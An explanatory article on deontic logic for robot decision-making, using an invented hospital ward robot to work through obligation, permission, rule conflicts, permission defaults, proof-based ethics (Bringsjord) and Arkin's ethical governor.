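# How robots choose actions by rules that say what is obligatory and what is forbidden

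## What obligatory, forbidden and permitted mean for a robot's actions

Some robots choose their actions using explicit rules that mark an action as obligatory, forbidden or permitted under certain conditions. The designers intend the robot to do what is obligatory and avoid what is forbidden. Choosing a single action from these rules can be hard, because they may not cover an action, may favour several actions at once, or may make the same action both obligatory and forbidden.

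The theory behind these words is deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and related notions. Scholars in the Islamic world were comparing the obligatory with the necessary by the tenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), but the modern subject dates from Georg Henrik von Wright's paper *Deontic Logic* (1956), first published in 1951. Computer scientists took it up later. McNamara and Prakken's survey of the field, *Introduction*, cites the view that deontic logic matters wherever a system has to reason about the difference between what ought to be and what is.

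### A ward robot

A small case makes the definitions easier to follow. The robot below is an invention, and so are its rules. It works on a hospital ward with two beds and has four candidate actions, of which it can do only one at a time: go to bed 1, go to bed 2, call the nurse, or stay at its station. Disinfecting is a fifth action, available only after the robot has been at an isolated bed (the bed of a patient whom the staff keep apart because of an infection). It has five rules:

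- W1: if a bed's alarm sounds, going to that bed is obligatory.
- W2: going to an isolated bed is forbidden.
- W3: staying at the station is forbidden while an alarm sounds.
- W4: calling the nurse at night is forbidden.
- W5: after the robot has been at an isolated bed, disinfecting is obligatory.

The robot can be in any of five situations, S1 to S5. The first four occur by day, and only S3 and S5 include any isolated beds.

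- S1: the alarm sounds at bed 1.
- S2: alarms sound at both beds.
- S3: the alarm sounds at bed 1, which is isolated.
- S4: no alarm sounds.
- S5: it is night, both beds are isolated, and the alarm sounds at bed 1.

### Four words defined from one

Write O(a) for "action a is obligatory" and ¬a for not doing a. The other words then follow:

- a is forbidden, F(a), when not doing it is obligatory: F(a) = O(¬a).
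- a is permitted, P(a), when it is not forbidden: P(a) = ¬F(a), which is the same as ¬O(¬a).
- a is optional when neither doing it nor leaving it undone is obligatory: ¬O(a) ∧ ¬O(¬a).

It makes no difference whether the definitions start from obligation or permission. Von Wright started from permission and defined an obligatory act as one we are not permitted to leave undone.

Von Wright defines the negation of an act a, written ¬a, as the act that an agent performs if and only if he does not perform a. The ward robot therefore performs "not going to bed 1" by going to bed 2, calling the nurse or staying where it is, so the negation is not a separate item on its list of actions. If one of these four actions is forbidden, the robot has three ways to comply, but if one is obligatory, it has only one.

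"Permitted" is also wider than "optional". In von Wright's example, a passenger in a smoking compartment may smoke or not smoke, so smoking is optional there (he calls it "indifferent"). In a non-smoking compartment, not smoking is still permitted, but it is also obligatory. Similarly, the ward robot is permitted to go to bed 1 in S1, although it is not free to do otherwise. Since "permitted" here means only "not forbidden", the definition does not distinguish an action that some rule expressly allows, which philosophers call strong permission, from one that no rule mentions, which they call weak permission.

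The definitions and ordinary propositional logic guarantee that every action is at least one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. It is a further assumption that no action is more than one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this assumption is equivalent to the claim that O(a) and O(¬a) never hold together. The ward rules challenge it, because in S3, W1 makes going to bed 1 obligatory and W2 makes it forbidden.

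### The axioms of standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic is the system logicians cite and study most. The letters p and q now stand for sentences, such as "the robot goes to bed 1". The system includes all of propositional logic, with modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q), and adds three principles about O.

| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)) | If "if p then q" is obligatory, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory. |
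| D | O(p) → ¬O(¬p) | If p is obligatory, then its opposite is not; what is obligatory is permitted. |
| Necessitation | If p is a theorem, then O(p) is a theorem | Whatever is true by logic alone is obligatory. |

Under K, a robot is also bound by what its obligations entail. If the designer makes it a fixed truth of the logic that the robot does only one candidate action at a time, then "If the robot goes to bed 1, it does not call the nurse" is a theorem, and by necessitation it is obligatory. Going to bed 1 is also obligatory in S1, so by K, not calling the nurse is obligatory. Calling the nurse is therefore forbidden by day, although no rule forbids it. The same reasoning forbids staying at the station without using W3, so W3 matters only if something sets W1 aside.

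K and necessitation together also imply that every logical consequence of something obligatory is itself obligatory. Alf Ross showed in 1941 why this is a problem, using the duty to mail a letter. "The letter is mailed" entails "the letter is mailed or burned", so it is obligatory that someone mail or burn the letter, and burning it would fulfil that obligation. In S1 the robot would likewise be obliged to go to bed 1 or stay at its station. Defenders of the principle reply that nobody who knew the stronger obligation would bother to state the weaker one. That may be a fair answer about conversation, but a program that searched the derived obligations for one it could satisfy with little effort would find the weaker one, so the designer has to make sure that the robot also satisfies the original obligation.

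D is a different sort of requirement because it falls on whoever writes the rules. The rules must never make an action both obligatory and forbidden. Von Wright reached this principle by asking whether an act and its negation could both be forbidden. Any agent who acts at all performs one or the other, so this would forbid acting altogether. At first he found that intuition gave no clear answer. Then he rewrote the case using his definitions. If the act and its negation are both forbidden, the act is both obligatory and forbidden, which he thought ordinary usage plainly rejects. His argument rests on how people use the words, so it does not guarantee that a hospital's rules will satisfy D. Von Wright also credits Aquinas with a distinction that bears on S5. Aquinas denied that a man could be obliged, as such, to choose between forbidden alternatives, but held that he could bring himself to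 such a choice by an earlier wrong, and the ward robot in S5 has committed none.

Necessitation makes "the robot goes to bed 1 or does not" obligatory. No action could violate this, so it gives the robot nothing to do. Von Wright left the principle out of his system because he held that logic does not settle whether such empty acts are obligatory. The usual defence is that it is convenient, since it places the system in a well-studied family of modal logics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* add that many people read it as "not everything is permissible", which excludes sets of norms with no force at all. Yet a situation without obligations seems possible, and the ward rules impose none in S4.

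The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* axiomatises the same logic differently, replacing K and D with smaller principles. One is O(p) ∧ O(q) → O(p ∧ q), which means that if two things are obligatory, doing both is obligatory. Another is that nothing contradictory is obligatory. A robot can satisfy both principles only if it can always meet all its obligations together, a requirement that is hard to see in the table. The ward robot in S2 cannot, because it would have to be on its way to two beds at once. In this logic, such a conflict implies that everything is obligatory.

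Standard deontic logic deliberately omits the principle O(p) → p, which would mean that every obligation is fulfilled. The corresponding principle does hold in the logic of necessity, where whatever is necessarily true is true. Ernst Mally's pioneering system of 1926 was defective because it made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case. Standard deontic logic allows for violations, so an action can be obligatory without being carried out. A robot therefore needs a further procedure that reads the statuses of actions and starts the motors.

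The usual semantics associates each situation with a set of acceptable (or "ideal") worlds, in which everything goes as the norms require. Claßen and Delgrande state in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions* that what is true in all such worlds is obligatory, what is true in some is permitted, and what is true in none is forbidden. In the ward example, there is one world for each of the four candidate actions, and a world is acceptable if the robot breaks no rule in it. In S1 only the world where the robot goes to bed 1 is acceptable, so that action is obligatory and the other three are forbidden. In S4 all four worlds are acceptable, so every action is optional. D corresponds to the assumption that at least one acceptable world always exists. This assumption fails in S2, S3 and S5, where every action breaks a rule.

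### Rule, label and verdict

Part of the trouble with the ward rules in three of the five situations comes from using one word, "obligatory", at different stages of the reasoning, so it would be hasty to call the rules nonsense there.

A rule is a conditional, such as W1. It applies when its condition is true, and it then labels an action. Two rules can label the same action differently. In S3, for example, going to bed 1 is obligatory under W1 and forbidden under W2. An action's verdict is its status under all the applicable rules together.

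Deontic logicians distinguish norms from propositions about norms, which is close to the distinction between rules and labels. An official who tells a driver "you may park here for one hour" can create a permission by saying so. A passer-by who says the same thing reports a permission that already exists, and only the report is straightforwardly true or false. The philosopher Carlos Alchourrón, as McNamara and Prakken recount, held that two conflicting obligations contradict each other only when the logic deals with the norms themselves. Statements about the norms can all be true together, because a description of an inconsistent rulebook can be consistent. Labels are reports in this sense. "Obligatory under W1" and "forbidden under W2" are both true of bed 1 in S3, and a program can store both without contradiction.

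The way a rule is written affects which label an action gets. Suppose the designer encodes W1 as "it is obligatory that, if the alarm sounds, the robot goes". The alarm sounding does not then by itself make going obligatory, and a robot able to silence the alarm could comply by doing so. If the designer instead writes "if the alarm sounds, it is obligatory that the robot goes", going becomes obligatory when the alarm sounds. Logicians call this step from fact to obligation factual detachment. Input/output logic, a family of systems that David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, is built around it. Each rule pairs a condition with a requirement, and the system applies the rules to the facts to produce a set of obligations.

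Ethics has older terms for labels and verdicts, which it calls prima facie obligations and obligations all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch when their child starts to choke. Keeping the promise and rushing the child to hospital are both prima facie obligations, but only the second is an obligation all things considered. Some logicians therefore hold that standard deontic logic describes only obligations all things considered. On that reading, D constrains verdicts but not labels, and S3 is a case that still needs a verdict. The logic can't supply that verdict, because it has no way to represent one obligation overriding another.

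### States of affairs and actions

The letters in the axioms stand for sentences that describe states of affairs, but a robot has to choose among actions. Von Wright's first system applied its operators to types of act, such as theft, rather than to individual acts. He later moved towards the logic of propositions that became standard. Goranko (2020), in *How deontic logic ought to be*, reports that von Wright struggled for more than fifty years with whether the operators should apply to acts or propositions, and changed his mind more than once.

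The choice affects how the robot can comply with W1 on the ward. If W1 is a requirement on the state of the world, that someone attend to the patient in bed 1, the robot might satisfy it by calling the nurse, but if W1 is a requirement on the robot's action, the robot has to go there itself. Claßen and Delgrande call the first kind of requirement "ought-to-be" and the second "ought-to-do". They argue that reasoning about the second requires a theory of action, because actions depend on one another through their preconditions and effects. In their example, a duty to help a neighbour may first require a trip to the hardware store for supplies. Similarly, the robot on the ward cannot disinfect until it has done something else.

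One way to join the two readings is to derive the status of an action from the states it leads to. In a system that Meyer published in 1988, an action is forbidden if performing it necessarily leads to a violation, and obligatory if not performing it does. Someone still has to specify which states count as violations. Only the state in which the action ends counts in this system. In later systems, the states along the way count too, which would matter if the robot's route to bed 2 ran through the isolation area around bed 1. Other logicians don't derive an action's status from states, and instead list which actions are permitted, forbidden or required.

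The ward rules are of this last, direct kind, in which each rule names an action and labels it. The labels in the five situations are as follows, with the rule responsible for each in brackets.

| Situation | Go to bed 1 | Go to bed 2 | Call the nurse | Stay at the station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: alarm at bed 1 | obligatory (W1) | no label | no label | forbidden (W3) |
| S2: alarms at both beds | obligatory (W1) | obligatory (W1) | no label | forbidden (W3) |
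| S3: alarm at bed 1, which is isolated | obligatory (W1), forbidden (W2) | no label | no label | forbidden (W3) |
| S4: no alarm | no label | no label | no label | no label |
| S5: night, both beds isolated, alarm at bed 1 | obligatory (W1), forbidden (W2) | forbidden (W2) | forbidden (W4) | forbidden (W3) |

The word "permitted" does not appear in the table because none of the five rules assigns that label. Disinfecting has no column because it is not yet a candidate action in any of the five situations. If the robot goes to bed 1 in S3, or to either bed in S5, disinfecting becomes a candidate action and W5 makes it obligatory.

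## How the labels pick an action

A table of labels does not yet move the robot. For that it needs a selection procedure, which takes the labelled candidate actions and returns the one to perform. The obvious procedure has two steps:

1. If a candidate action is obligatory, do it.
2. If no candidate action is obligatory, choose one that is not forbidden.

In S1 the robot finds that going to bed 1 is obligatory, and it goes there. The same two steps are harder in the other four situations.

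### When the procedure returns exactly one action

A is the set of candidate actions, Ob is the set of those labelled "obligatory", and Fb is the set of those labelled "forbidden". An action may be in both Ob and Fb, or in neither. If Ob has any members, step 1 returns all of them. If Ob is empty, step 2 returns every action in A that is not in Fb. The procedure settles the choice when it returns exactly one action and that action is not forbidden.

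If several actions are obligatory, step 1 returns them all, but the robot can do only one, so the choice is still open. If exactly one action is obligatory, step 1 returns it, whatever labels the other actions carry. That settles the choice unless the action is also forbidden, in which case the robot can perform it only by breaking a rule. If no action is obligatory, step 2 returns the actions that are not forbidden, which settles the choice only if there is exactly one. So the procedure succeeds only when exactly one action is obligatory and it is not forbidden, or when no action is obligatory and exactly one action is not forbidden.

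| Obligatory actions | Actions not forbidden | What the procedure returns | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, not forbidden | one or more | that action | S1 |
| one, also forbidden | one or more | an action that breaks a rule | S3 |
| one, also forbidden | none | an action that breaks a rule | S5 |
| several | any number | several actions, of which the robot can do one | S2 |
| none | one | that action | S5 by day, without W1 |
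| none | several | several actions, none of them forbidden | S4 |
| none | none | nothing | S5 without W1 |

The order of the two steps matters in S3. The robot looks for obligations first, so it goes to the isolated bed. If it discarded forbidden actions first, it would either go to bed 2 or call the nurse while the alarm at bed 1 kept sounding. In S5, the reversed procedure would return nothing. By choosing the order, the programmer therefore ranks W1 against W2, perhaps without noticing, and without anyone at the hospital having compared the alarm with the risk of infection.

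Standard deontic logic would remove most of these rows if the designer also fixed it as true that the robot does exactly one of the four actions. Axiom D rules out an action that is both obligatory and forbidden. It also rules out two obligatory actions, since each would make the other forbidden. If all four actions were forbidden, the robot would be obliged to do none of them, which contradicts the fixed truth that it does one. If three are forbidden, the fourth is obligatory because it is the only way to comply. The remaining rows have either one obligatory action or several optional ones.

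This guarantee holds only for consistent rules. The ward rules are inconsistent in S2, so the logic makes everything obligatory there. A program that ran step 1 on the derived obligations would therefore return all four actions, including staying at the station.

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) gives a similar case analysis for legal rules. Its truth table lists the types of rule that can bear on an act and gives the overall conclusion for each combination. The act is permitted if there are permission rules and no obligations or interdictions. The rules conflict if they include an interdiction and a permission, an obligation and an interdiction, or an obligation and a "facultative" rule, which allows people not to do the act. Unlike the two-step procedure, this table marks an interdiction and an express permission as a conflict. But it deals with a single act, so it could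 not detect the problem in S2, where each bed is labeled "obligatory" but the robot cannot visit both.

The labels can also come from a test instead of a list of rules like W1 to W5. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) describes a test, drawing on Kant, in which a machine checks whether the maxim behind a possible action is consistent and classes the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The machine would still need a procedure for selecting an action, and if it classed two actions as obligatory, it would be in the same position as the ward robot in S2.

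### Choosing among the actions that remain

In S4 no action has a label. All four actions pass step 2 if weak permission is enough, and none passes if the designer requires strong (express) permission.

If all four pass, the robot needs a second criterion, and the natural one is its task. If the staff have asked for linen from bed 2, it goes to bed 2, and if its battery is low, it stays at the station to charge. If the task doesn't settle the choice either, the robot can pick at random without breaking a rule.

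The labels have to take priority over the task, because otherwise the task can outweigh them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) studies a simulated robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People walk on the bridge and sometimes fall into the river. The robot must not push anyone off and must rescue anyone in the water. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and adjusting its behaviour to the numerical rewards they bring.

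One reward that Dargasz considers adds the two concerns together, giving +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for pushing someone into the water. Leaving aside rescues and the discount on later rewards, a robot that pushes one person off the bridge and delivers the package scores 0, the same as a robot that never delivers. So if someone stood in the way and did not move, the robot would have no reason to prefer waiting to pushing. Under the two-step procedure, the robot would rule out the push before it considered the package.

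### Proving that an action is permissible

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) require more than the absence of a prohibition. Their robots may perform an action only if there is a proof that it is permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. They set two conditions: robots take only permissible actions, and robots perform all the relevant actions that are obligatory for them, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". Step 2 of the obvious procedure serves the first condition and step 1 serves the second. The qualification covers S2, S3 and S5, the situations where the obvious procedure fails, so the conditions leave open what the robot should do there.

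Human overseers first choose an ethical code and write it in English. Bringsjord and colleagues have no preference among ethical theories and would let a hospital apply utilitarian reasoning to doses of painkillers and a stricter, duty-based view to mercy killing. Specialists then translate the code into formulas. They add general truths, such as that "later than" is a transitive relation, and facts about the place, such as the hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, uses all of this. In the slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) condenses the method into four steps: humans select the code, formalise it and mechanise the logic, and from then on every action must be provably permissible.

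The main argument for proof over testing is that a robot may pass every trial and still fail in the next case, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are. That is correct, but the assurance then depends on the truth of the premises, which in this method include an ethical code, a translation of that code and a description of the hospital.

The demand for proof also changes what happens in S4. In S1 the robot can use D to prove that going to bed 1 is permissible, because the action is obligatory. In S4 it has no rule to reason from. It cannot prove that going to bed 2 is forbidden, but that does not prove that going there is permissible. It cannot prove that staying at the station is permissible either, so a strict reading of the first condition forbids everything it could do, including doing nothing. Bringsjord and colleagues expect a real code to place every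 basic action in one of the three categories, which would avoid the problem but make the code much longer.

### The intensive-care example

The worked example is set in 2020, then fourteen years away, in an intensive-care unit with two robots, R1 and R2. R1 looks after a patient on life support who should gradually come off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. Each robot could take one harmful action. R1 could terminate life support without authorisation to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them. R2 could delay the pain medication to save the hospital money.

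The philosopher John Horty designed the logic for agents, and Murakami later axiomatised it. It has two operators that standard deontic logic lacks, one for "this robot ought to see to it that p" and another for "this robot sees to it that p". Bringsjord and colleagues use these operators to write four candidate codes. They call two of the codes O and O*, though O here does not stand for the obligation operator.

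| Code | Requirement | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 terminates life support | no |
| J* | as in J, and R2 delays the medication | no |
| O | R2 does not delay the medication | no |
| O* | as in O, and R1 does not terminate life support | yes |

In the example, the two robots' actions combine into four outcomes, which are graded with plus and minus signs. More exclamation marks mean a more extreme outcome.

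| | R2 gives the medication on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 continues life support | +!! | − |
| R1 terminates life support | −! | −!! |

Bringsjord and colleagues then put one query to the system for each code: if this code is in force, does the outcome +!! follow? The answer is yes only for O*. They need one further premise to get it, which is that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, and the premise adds that the robot then does see to it that p. The derivation runs as follows:

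1. O* includes O, so R2 ought to see to it that it does not delay the medication.
2. By the additional clause in O*, R1 ought to see to it that it does not terminate life support.
3. These obligations are stringent, so both robots do as they ought.
4. Life support continues and the medication arrives on time, which the grading marks as +!!.

The queries for the other codes fail for different reasons. J obliges R1 to terminate life support, and J* obliges both robots to do harm. O requires nothing harmful, but it contains no rule about R1. A situation in which R2 gives the drug on time and R1 switches off the life support is consistent with O, and this one counterexample makes the proof fail. A well-meant code can therefore fail through a gap, a situation in which no rule covers a candidate action.

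### What the proof establishes

The result is that the best outcome occurs if O* is in force, the obligations are stringent, the robots meet them, and the grading is right. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that neither robot can commit a misdeed under O*, but that conclusion depends heavily on the premise that the obligations are stringent. They had set out to find how humans can ensure that robots behave correctly, and the premise supplies a large part of the answer. Engineers still have to build a robot that does what it has proved it ought to do, and the proof is not evidence that they have succeeded. Bringsjord and colleagues leave it to human oversight to determine whether the obligations are stringent.

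The overseers suppose each code in turn and adopt the one that guarantees the best outcome. Bringsjord and colleagues grade outcomes with symbols instead of numbers so as not to imply a utilitarian measure, and the symbols leave open how anyone arrives at the grades. But the grades still determine which code is chosen. If someone had written +!! beside the outcome in which both robots do harm, the same four queries would have returned a single yes, for J*. The proof shows which code leads to a result that the overseers already want. That is useful when a code has hundreds of rules and nobody can foresee their joint effect, but it gives no independent reason to think the code is right.

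The example also leaves out the hard cases. Each robot either does one thing or refrains from it, and no code puts two labels on the same action or gives a robot two competing duties, so the example doesn't show how the phrase about ties and conflicts would apply. The queries compare codes before anyone switches the robot on, rather than selecting an action while it is running. Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledge that their two conditions don't cover what a robot should do once someone has violated an obligation.

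The May 2006 manuscript also contains a small example of the risk in translation. Its formula for J* gives the duty to delay the medication to R2, while the English sentence beneath it gives that duty to R1. The surrounding text makes the intention clear to a human reader, but a theorem prover would use the formula, whichever version the overseers had approved.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, encoded the example again for a different theorem prover, Hyper. They used standard deontic logic, because they considered Horty's logic not essentially different from it, and translated the formulas in stages into a form that Hyper accepts. They asked whether O* could be in force while some acceptable world lacked the best outcome. Hyper took 0.048 seconds to show that this was impossible, or about 2.6 seconds with part of the translation included.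 The other three codes again failed to guarantee the outcome. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) presents the same approach.

Bringsjord and colleagues can prove that the best outcome actually happens only because they assume that the robots meet their obligations. Furbach and colleagues do not make this assumption in the second encoding. They prove that the best outcome holds in every acceptable world, which means that under O* it ought to happen. Standard deontic logic does not allow us to infer from this that it does happen.

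### Referring the decision to humans

When automated reasoning can't determine whether an action is permissible, forbidden or obligatory, Bringsjord and colleagues have the robot suspend its behaviour and consult a team of human overseers. The overseers work out the answer with an interactive system that lets them use theorem provers and reason about the logic itself. Bringsjord says in his slides that the overseers are needed because machines are "such dim reasoners".

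The robot may have no verdict because the rules conflict or because the proof search has not finished. According to the slides, provability is a Σ1 problem, which means a program can confirm that a proof exists but may run forever if there isn't one. Some logics, however, including Horty's, are decidable, so a program can always reach an answer eventually. Bringsjord and colleagues also estimate that a realistic application would need no more than about four million formulas, which they believed the provers of the time could handle fast enough. Even so, a robot beside a patient would need a time limit, after which it counts the search as a failure and asks for help.

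Suspension is easy to justify in S4, where nothing urgent is happening, but harder when an alarm is sounding. The ward robot suspends its behaviour by staying at its station, which W3 forbids in S2, S3 and S5. In S5, W4 also forbids it to call the nurse, so if the nurse is the human it would consult, the referral breaks both rules. Doing nothing is a candidate action and has labels like any other. A designer who relies on referral therefore has to exempt waiting and asking from the rules, or accept that they are sometimes violations.

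### Filters and generators

Step 1 of the obvious procedure needs a generator, which proposes obligatory actions, while step 2 needs a filter, which vetoes proposed actions. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who designed the "ethical governor" for military robots, drew a similar contrast in an interview with Robohub between prohibitions, which specify what a robot cannot do, and obligations, which specify what it must do in particular circumstances.

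Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of filter a shield, and Dargasz describes two types. A post-shield checks the action the robot has chosen and either allows it or substitutes a safe default. In one version, the robot submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. A pre-shield removes the impermissible actions before the robot chooses.

Neither a pre-shield nor a post-shield is enough in S1 if it checks only for "forbidden" labels. Suppose the robot's errand is to collect linen from bed 2, and its planner proposes going there. No rule forbids that, so a post-shield allows it. A pre-shield removes the option of staying at the station but leaves the errand available. With either shield working as designed, the robot fetches the linen while the patient in bed 1 waits.

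Rewriting an obligation as a set of prohibitions does not always let a filter enforce it. If going to bed 1 is obligatory, the filter should veto every other action. This works if the planner proposes going to bed 1, but a planner that handles linen may never propose it. A post-shield that rejects every proposal falls back on its default, and if that default is to stay at the station, the robot breaks W3. The designer can make going to bed 1 the default instead, but then the component has to work out which action is obligatory and propose it, which is what a generator does.

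No such rewriting works for duties without a deadline. Dargasz explains why with a distinction from the theory of programs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and however long the robot has gone without doing it, some continuation would still satisfy the requirement. In Dargasz's example, a variant of the bridge, people who fall into the water cannot get out but do not drown, and the robot ought to rescue them eventually.

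W1 has no deadline either. If it means only that the robot must go to bed 1 at some point after the alarm, a filter can never catch a violation. However many errands the robot has run, it can still comply by going to bed 1 next, so the filter has no grounds to veto the latest errand. The robot could therefore run errands forever, passing every check, and never attend to the patient.

If W1 gave the robot a deadline of two minutes to arrive, a failure would be clear once that time had passed. The filter could then veto any errand that would make the robot late, although it would need data on how long each journey takes. Dargasz notes a problem with strict limits: if the designer tolerates no pushing and no drowning at all, every action may be impermissible in some situations.

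Dargasz therefore treats the two duties on the bridge differently. Not pushing people is a "moral constraint", which a shield can enforce while the robot continues its delivery. Rescuing them is a "moral task", which requires the robot to put the package aside and pursue another goal. Dargasz trains a separate part of the system to do this. A reasoning unit determines which obligations apply and activates the appropriate part.

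The "deontic" agent in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) falls between a filter and a generator. Before each step of its task, it compares the state its planned action would produce with the states the available alternatives would produce. If an alternative leads to a normatively preferable state, the agent takes it instead and then continues the task. It does more than veto, since it finds the replacement itself. But in the rescue domain where it operates, its preferences concern only avoiding hazards. Unlike several other agents in the paper, it does not seek out victims beyond those its assigned task requires.

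## Actions that no rule mentions

The ward rules do not label any of the robot's four actions in S4. In S1, they leave two actions unlabeled, going to bed 2 and calling the nurse. The designer has to decide how the robot should treat unlabeled actions, and there are two simple defaults. The permissive default permits any action the rules do not forbid, while the strict default forbids any action they do not expressly allow.

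### Weak and strong permission

The permissive default requires only weak permission, meaning that no rule forbids the act, while the strict default requires strong permission. Von Wright drew this distinction in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*. He called an act strongly permitted if it is not forbidden and is also subject to a norm, which roughly means that whoever issues the norms has considered the act and decided to allow it. Every strongly permitted act is therefore weakly permitted, but the reverse need not hold.

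A strong permission can also follow from other norms. In S1, W1 makes going to bed 1 obligatory, and what is obligatory is permitted, so the robot has strong permission to go there. In S4 it has only weak permission to call the nurse, because no rule deals with calling the nurse by day.

Von Wright had earlier treated permission as the mere absence of a prohibition, and in this chapter he calls that view a serious error. One of his reasons is that nobody can list every possible act, since new kinds appear as skills and institutions change. Before people had tobacco, no lawgiver could have decided whether to allow smoking. A robot's abilities also change. If a software update enables the ward robot to open the medicine cabinet, none of its five rules forbids this, but nobody at the hospital has decided to allow it.

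*Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* points out that a child cannot claim permission to smoke just because nobody has forbidden it. The point is about personal commands, which the paper distinguishes from moral obligation. The ward rules are closer to commands because a hospital issues them to a machine.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) describes the same distinction in terms of preference. In its example, a norm allows people either to have a cat or not to have one, while no norm mentions bobcats. The norms rank the two options for cats equally, but do not rank the options for bobcats at all. Standard deontic logic cannot represent this difference, because it counts having a cat and having a bobcat as permitted. The difference matters for a robot that picks at random among permitted actions, because it may pick one that nobody has judged acceptable.

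### The two defaults on the ward

Under the permissive default, the robot may do any of its four actions in S4. In S1, calling the nurse has no label, so a program that checked only labels would count it as permitted, although W1 indirectly rules it out. The robot's program therefore has to work out which actions the obligations exclude before it applies the default.

The strict default forbids all four actions in S4, just as Bringsjord's demand for proof did. Von Wright pointed out that if the rules permit neither doing something nor refraining from it, the general principle forbids both, which he considers logically impossible. The principle works only if, for every act open to an agent, the rules permit either doing it or refraining from it. Writing such rules would require a complete list of acts, which he thinks nobody can make. The permissive default avoids this problem because doing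 something and refraining from it can both be permitted.

Von Wright also describes a weaker, consistent version of the strict default. It forbids every act that the rules do not permit, but always allows refraining. On the ward, the designer could apply it by exempting "stay at the station". The robot would then have exactly one permitted action in S4. It would break no rule by staying, but it would not fetch linen until someone wrote a permission for that errand, and every other errand would need its own permission too.

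Even with the exemption, the strict default can leave the robot with nothing it may do. Suppose that in S1 a locked door keeps the robot from bed 1, leaving three actions. W3 forbids staying at the station while the alarm sounds. The strict default forbids both going to bed 2 and calling the nurse, because no rule allows either. Under the permissive default, the robot may call the nurse, who could go to the patient.

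The choice of default depends on which mistakes are worse. A permissive default allows actions that nobody has thought about, such as opening the medicine cabinet, while a strict default blocks harmless and useful ones. A designer can use different defaults for different actions, for example by requiring explicit permission to open the cabinet but not to handle linen.

### When a program finds no prohibition

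A program may fail to derive a prohibition even though a rule forbids the action. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) uses defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless another applicable rule defeats them. In one example, a rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Nothing establishes which rule is stronger, so the logic yields neither a prohibition on entering nor an obligation to enter. Both entering and staying out are therefore weakly permitted.

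The same thing would happen to the ward robot in S3, where W1 and W2 clash over bed 1 and cancel out. The program would report that going to bed 1 is weakly permitted, as it would for calling the nurse in S4, where no rule applies to the action. To tell these cases apart, the program has to record which rules applied as well as what it derived from them.

Governatori and colleagues also explain why a designer should not express a permission as an obligation. Suppose one rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights, and another, intended as an exception, makes them obligatory where a sign says "U-turn permitted". If the second rule is stronger, every driver who reaches the sign must make a U-turn. If nobody knows which is stronger, a U-turn is only weakly permitted. They therefore include rules that block a prohibition without requiring anything. Their system runs in linear time, so the search for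 a prohibition always ends, unlike the open-ended proof search that Bringsjord described.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor applies the strict default only to the use of lethal force. The governor sits between the robot's control system and its actuators and checks each proposal to use lethal force before the robot acts on it. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan presented it in 2009 as a component for autonomous weapons and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers generally credit Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

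The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, while the obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The program stores each rule with its type, origin, description, logical condition, and a flag that switches it on or off. For example, one prohibition applies when the system has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark.

The governor considers these rules only if someone has authorised the use of force and accepted responsibility for it, and if the system is sufficiently certain what the target is. It then proceeds as follows:

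1. It checks all the active prohibitions. If any of them applies, it suppresses the force.
2. It checks the active obligations. If none of them applies, it suppresses the force, but one is enough to continue.
3. It searches for the way of using force that would do the least harm to civilians and their property. If no option keeps the harm within a limit that depends on the target's military importance, it suppresses the force.
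4. If the proposal has passed all three checks, it allows the force.

The governor suppresses an action by replacing it with a "null response". In the prototype, the robot then resumes its mission, and the governor notifies the planning system of the constraint that stopped the action. In a later account, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner add that the governor may substitute an acceptable alternative.

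The first two checks give four possible cases.

| Does a prohibition apply? | Does an obligation apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | force, if the harm is within the limit |
| no | no | no force |
| yes | yes | no force |
| yes | no | no force |

Arkin and colleagues needed only ordinary predicate logic, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. "Obligation" and "prohibition" are therefore in effect the names of two lists. No axiom such as D connects them, so their relationship depends entirely on the order in which the system checks the lists. Arkin and colleagues suggest that deontic logic would be a better fit for healthcare, where the reasoning has to go deeper.

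When no rule forbids or requires force, standard deontic logic would make it optional, but the governor suppresses it. Force is therefore never "permitted but not required". This is the consistent version of the strict default, because the robot may always refrain. The governor does not check the robot's other behaviour, which in practice falls under the permissive default. If the ward robot had to pass the same checks for every movement, it would do nothing in S4.

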